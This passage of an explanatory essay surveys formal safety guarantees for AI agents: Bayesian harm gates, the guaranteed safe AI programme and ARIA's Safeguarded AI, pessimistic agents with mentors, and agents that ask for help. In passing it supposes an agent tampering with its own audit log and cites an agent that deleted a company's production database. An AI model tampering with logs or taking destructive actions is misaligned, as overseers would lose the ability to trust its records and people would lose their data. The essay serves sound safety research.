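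The prior weight of the true theory limits $\alpha$. Nobody knows this weight, so the designer has to assume a minimum. Each yes-or-no question about the world halves the weight if the prior gives both answers equal probability, and $\alpha$ has to halve with it. After fifty such questions, a theory with a weight of around one in $10^{16}$ could block an action.

The gate can also block a harmless script permanently, because blocking the hundredth run prevents the result that could refute the third theory. If the list had included a similar theory for each earlier run, each with a prior weight of 0.1%, the gate would have blocked the script from the start.

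If the true theory isn't on the list, the guarantee no longer holds. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and two theories, one in which the coin is biased towards heads and one in which it is equally biased towards tails. The weights swing forever between near certainty in one wrong theory and near certainty in the other.

When an agent can edit its own audit log, one theory may define harm by what actually happens and another by what the log records. While the log is accurate, the two theories predict the same observations, so no evidence can separate them. But if $\alpha$ is small enough, both are likely to stay in the set. The gate can then block the first attempt to tamper with the log, provided the first theory counts tampering as harm.

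### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had a random selection of ten features. Its average payout was the number of its features that also appeared on a hidden list, with random noise added to each payout. An episode ended after 25 steps, or earlier if a payout went above a set limit and the machine exploded. The agent favoured arms that it expected to pay well, so pursuing reward made an explosion more likely.

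There were 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start. The experiment compared four gates over 10,000 episodes: the rule for independent data, the rule for dependent data, a plain weighted average, and a gate that uses the true risk, which the other gates don't have.

With a low threshold, the cheating gate and the plain average both had almost no explosions. When $\alpha$ was near 1, the rule for dependent data rarely blocked anything, and the machine often exploded. When $\alpha$ was near 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. At intermediate values, it performed much like the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the rule for dependent data with a low $\alpha$, although its assumption of independence didn't hold here.

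The theorem guarantees a correct bound with probability at least $1-1{,}024\,\alpha$. A 95% guarantee therefore needs an $\alpha$ of about 0.00005, and above 0.001 there is no guarantee. At larger values of $\alpha$, the gate overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly on the safer arms. On arms with a true risk of 50%, it usually underestimated the risk when $\alpha$ was large. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule to a plain average unless $\alpha$ is small enough for the proof to apply, and the rule may then block too much to be useful.

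### From one action to the whole run

In the experiment, "harm" meant an explosion at the next step. A limit on that risk adds up over a run like any other per-step limit. If the gate blocks every action whose estimated risk is above $\varepsilon$, the total risk over $T$ steps is at most

$$c+1-(1-\varepsilon)^T .$$

The first term covers the chance that the true theory drops out of the set, and the rest is the chain-rule bound. With a 10% threshold, even the "cheating" gate, which knows the true theory, allowed many explosions. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of an explosion, give a 93% chance of at least one.

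To keep the total risk at 1% over 500 steps, a designer could set $c$ to 0.5% and $\varepsilon$ to one in 100,000. The cleanup script would then need about 380 harmless runs in a sandbox before the gate could exclude the theory that the script has a 2% risk of harm. The sandbox would also have to behave like the real system.

The theorem applies to any yes-or-no event, so a gate can check the risk that the run ends in harm instead of only the risk from the next step. In the four-state example, a gate with a 10% threshold on the next step would let the agent gain write permission, which carries no immediate risk, and then keep writing at a 2% risk each time. With the same threshold on the rest of the run, the gate would let the run start, because the risk is 9.1%, but stop it once the agent had write permission, because the risk is then 18.2%. If the gate ends the run at its first refusal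 and stopping is harmless, the first check alone limits the total risk to the threshold.

This definition removes the factor of $T$, but each theory then has to predict everything the agent will do later and how the environment will respond. That is much harder than predicting whether one command will delete a file.

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems. The first is overcaution, for which they suggest a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. Two more concern computation, since the gate has to estimate the posterior weights and then search for a worrying theory while the agent waits. The fourth is that a complete theory of the world is too large to handle, so a practical method would need bounds that work with partial explanations. The fifth is how to turn a natural-language description of harm into an event with a probability. The last is how to allow for errors if a neural network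 estimates any of these quantities, especially if the agent has learned to exploit the errors.

### The guaranteed safe AI programme

This work belongs to a wider research programme that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define by three components:

- A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
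- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

In Bengio and colleagues' method, the weighted theories are the world model, the harm event is the specification, and the comparison with a threshold is the verifier. A barrier function also fits this three-part scheme. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure scores 9. Their scale for world models starts at having no model and ends at a proof that needs no model because it covers every possible world. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks just above having no model.

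A safety proof depends on the accuracy of its world model. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system that provably meets its specification according to a model that is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step. The system is then safe for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so the guarantee weakens as the run gets longer, even if the proof holds forever in the model.

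Critics doubt that good enough world models are possible. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. For instance, engineers formally verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this only ruled out certain faults in the code and didn't guarantee a landing. Dickson also considers what it would take to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless to people. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

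Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Using a world model leaves a problem unsolved, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out directly what could go wrong, and also argues that neural networks have far too many weights to verify. That is true with current tools, but it matters less for a gate, which can check each action without analysing the network that proposed it.

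Dalrymple and colleagues gave three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Second, if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate models of the world must be possible. Third, every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

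The third reply is the strongest. The first works only if the model's uncertainty covers what its designers failed to think of. The second doesn't apply to ordinary accidents, since the agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed a token and a single call, not an accurate model of the world. A commenter on Dickson's essay also objected that it criticizes a more ambitious proposal than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain listed pathogens, which doesn't require simulating the human body.

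Dickson's objection is weaker for agents that work inside software. A database's permission system already consists of exact rules, so we can infer a good deal about what will happen from a proof about those rules. The objection becomes stronger again when the agent sends an email or a person has to approve a request.

Other researchers still consider world models worth pursuing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes verifiable ones on its agenda but acknowledges that they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models as they work, with a measurable error between the model and a simpler version that a verifier can analyse. But accurate prediction wouldn't be enough, because errors in memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe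 decisions, as Yu (2026) stresses in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works.

Safeguarded AI, the largest test of the programme, has changed direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding the project in 2024, under Dalrymple. It originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the project cancelled a planned strand of machine-learning research because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the needed skills anyway.

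Ammann, who now directs the project, reports in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from that strand to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The project, which is due to end in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Its tools should support certificates such as barrier functions and supermartingales. The new focus suits the method because software is easier to model than a human body, but it leaves the original question about gatekeepers mostly untested.

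### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

The mentor that Bengio and colleagues suggest as a remedy for overcaution comes from earlier work. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that is cautious itself, so it needs no separate gate. Like the Bayesian gate, it keeps a weighted list of world models that may depend on the whole history. At each step it does the following:

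1. It keeps the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds a chosen level $\beta$, such as 95%.
2. For each possible policy, meaning a complete plan for how to act after any history, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts. It chooses the policy for which this worst case is best.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well the mentor would do. If the mentor's expected reward beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero, the mentor acts instead.

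The reward in these calculations covers the entire future, with later rewards counting for less. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that its probability of handing over to the mentor falls towards zero.

Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened. For any such event within a chosen level of complexity, a high enough $\beta$ makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause it. For example, if nobody has yet deleted a production database, the agent will probably not do so, even without being told that this would be bad. The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, so it has no factor of $T$.

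For each plausible world model, the list also includes a version in which the event leads to zero reward forever. The two make identical predictions until the event happens, so no evidence can distinguish them beforehand. A pessimistic enough agent takes the bad version seriously and avoids the event. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards are always above zero, so zero reward forever is worse than anything the agent will experience.

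The theorem covers each event separately. It couldn't cover all events at once, because every action makes something happen for the first time. It also protects only against an event's first occurrence. If the mentor once deletes an old production database for a good reason, the theorem no longer covers later deletions of production databases. Assuming so little about the environment also makes the agent's choices impossible to compute exactly.

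### Why too few questions make catastrophe likely

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids Bayesian inference because of this drawback. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff of a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, so the agent aims to maximize the product of the payoffs. The agent never sees these payoffs, because in practice one observes only whether a catastrophe happens, not how likely it was.

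The goal is for the agent's chance of survival to approach the mentor's as the run gets longer, while the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question falls to zero. Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general. If that share falls to zero, the worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 100%, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof represents each situation as a random number between 0 and 1. It divides this range into many sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in any other. The risk of the risky action is zero at the edges of a section and rises to a maximum of half the section's width in the middle.

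Suppose a run has a million steps and 30,000 sections, and the agent may ask 1,000 questions. It learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest, so it chooses wrongly about 483,000 times. Each wrong choice has an average risk of one in 120,000, but together they leave the agent with about a 2% chance of survival. Asking in every section would be safe, but the proof can always use more sections than the agent has questions.

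### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

The agent in this example can't learn from its questions because the mentor's behaviour has no overall pattern. Plaut and colleagues therefore add two assumptions to get a positive result. The first is that the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity with either the VC dimension or the related Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force even the best learner to make. The VC version also requires that the situations aren't too concentrated in any small region.

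The other assumption is local generalization. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action there, then

$$|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

Doing in one situation what the mentor would do in a similar one is almost as safe. The extra risk is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the situations.

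The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following. On a small random share of steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer. Otherwise, it draws a policy according to the weights and takes the action that policy recommends if the mentor gave the same answer in a sufficiently similar situation. If not, it asks the mentor.

The random questions limit how often the agent is wrong, and the similarity test limits how much risk each mistake can add. With one-dimensional situations and a million steps, the agent makes roughly 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of about one in 10,000, for a total of about 1%. Both the risk and the number of questions grow quickly with the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table gives the theorem's rates for a million steps, without constants and logarithmic factors.

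| Dimensions | Risk beyond the mentor's | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 6% | 250,000 |
| 10 | 52% | 720,000 |

With ten dimensions, halving the extra risk takes a run about two million times as long. These are upper limits, so the algorithm may do better on real tasks. But ten numbers would describe a coding agent's situation very crudely.

### Irreversible environments

The 2024 result compares the agent with a mentor who faces the same situations, so it doesn't penalize the agent for getting into dangerous situations that the mentor would have avoided. In the file-system example, an agent might gain write permission it doesn't need and then handle it as carefully as the mentor would. It would score well even though the mentor would never have taken the permission.

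*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place but acts independently. The agent also has to earn reward, and nobody resets it after a mistake. To show why the agent needs help, the paper gives an example with two untried actions, one leading permanently to "Heaven" and the other permanently to "Hell". Without a mentor, the agent can't tell which is which.

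The argument has three stages. The first turns an algorithm that sees the mentor's action at every step into one that asks for it only occasionally. The second adds the test for unfamiliar situations, which lets the algorithm avoid catastrophe. The third proves that any algorithm with this kind of guarantee, without modification, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The third stage works because the agent never sees the payoffs, so its behavior doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The guarantee must therefore hold for every definition of catastrophe at once, including "entering this particular set of states", so the agent's chance of being in any set of states stays close to the mentor's. If the agent can't leave an unsafe state once it enters one, its risk of harm over the whole run exceeds the mentor's by at most an amount that shrinks as the run gets longer.

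This is close to the bound an operator wants, but it again assumes the Markov property and requires the agent to observe the full state. The problem with dimensions also remains. For ten dimensions and a million steps, the rates allow about 530,000 questions and an average loss of half the maximum reward per step. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

### What it would take to meet the assumptions

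| Work | What replaces the known model | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Weighted theories, one of them true | The risk of each proposed action |
| Cohen and Hutter | Weighted world models, one of them true, and a mentor | The first occurrence of a given event, over the agent's whole life |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | A mentor and a measure of similarity | The whole run, compared with a mentor in the same situations |
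| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | A mentor, a measure of similarity and Markov transitions | The whole run, compared with the mentor's own run |

The Bayesian methods require the list to contain a theory that gives the right probabilities for everything the agent observes. On a company's servers, that includes service failures and other people's edits to files. A designer could have a language model write many candidate theories as short programs, a method that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss for building world models. This would make the list longer but wouldn't show that it contains a correct theory. A longer list also gives each theory less weight, so the gate has to account for a larger number of unlikely theories and block more actions.

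Measuring similarity is the difficult part of the mentor-based methods. The agent needs accurate distances to earlier situations, though it doesn't need to know how to represent situations as points in space. Plaut and colleagues argue that a good representation would separate cases that look alike but differ in risk. That is reasonable for two shell commands that differ by one space, but a program that can identify the dangerous one has already solved much of the problem the mentor was meant to solve.

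The mentor also has to choose actions itself, rather than approve the agent's proposals. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may never cause a complicated disaster by accident, yet fail to recognize the steps towards one when an agent proposes them. Few people could demonstrate the right action 100,000 times in a run, but both lines of work allow the mentor to be another program. An operator might use a slower, more restricted agent with a good record.

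The whole bound would then depend on that record, because all of Plaut and colleagues' guarantees are relative to the mentor. An agent that learns to match its mentor perfectly also has the mentor's risk over a long run.
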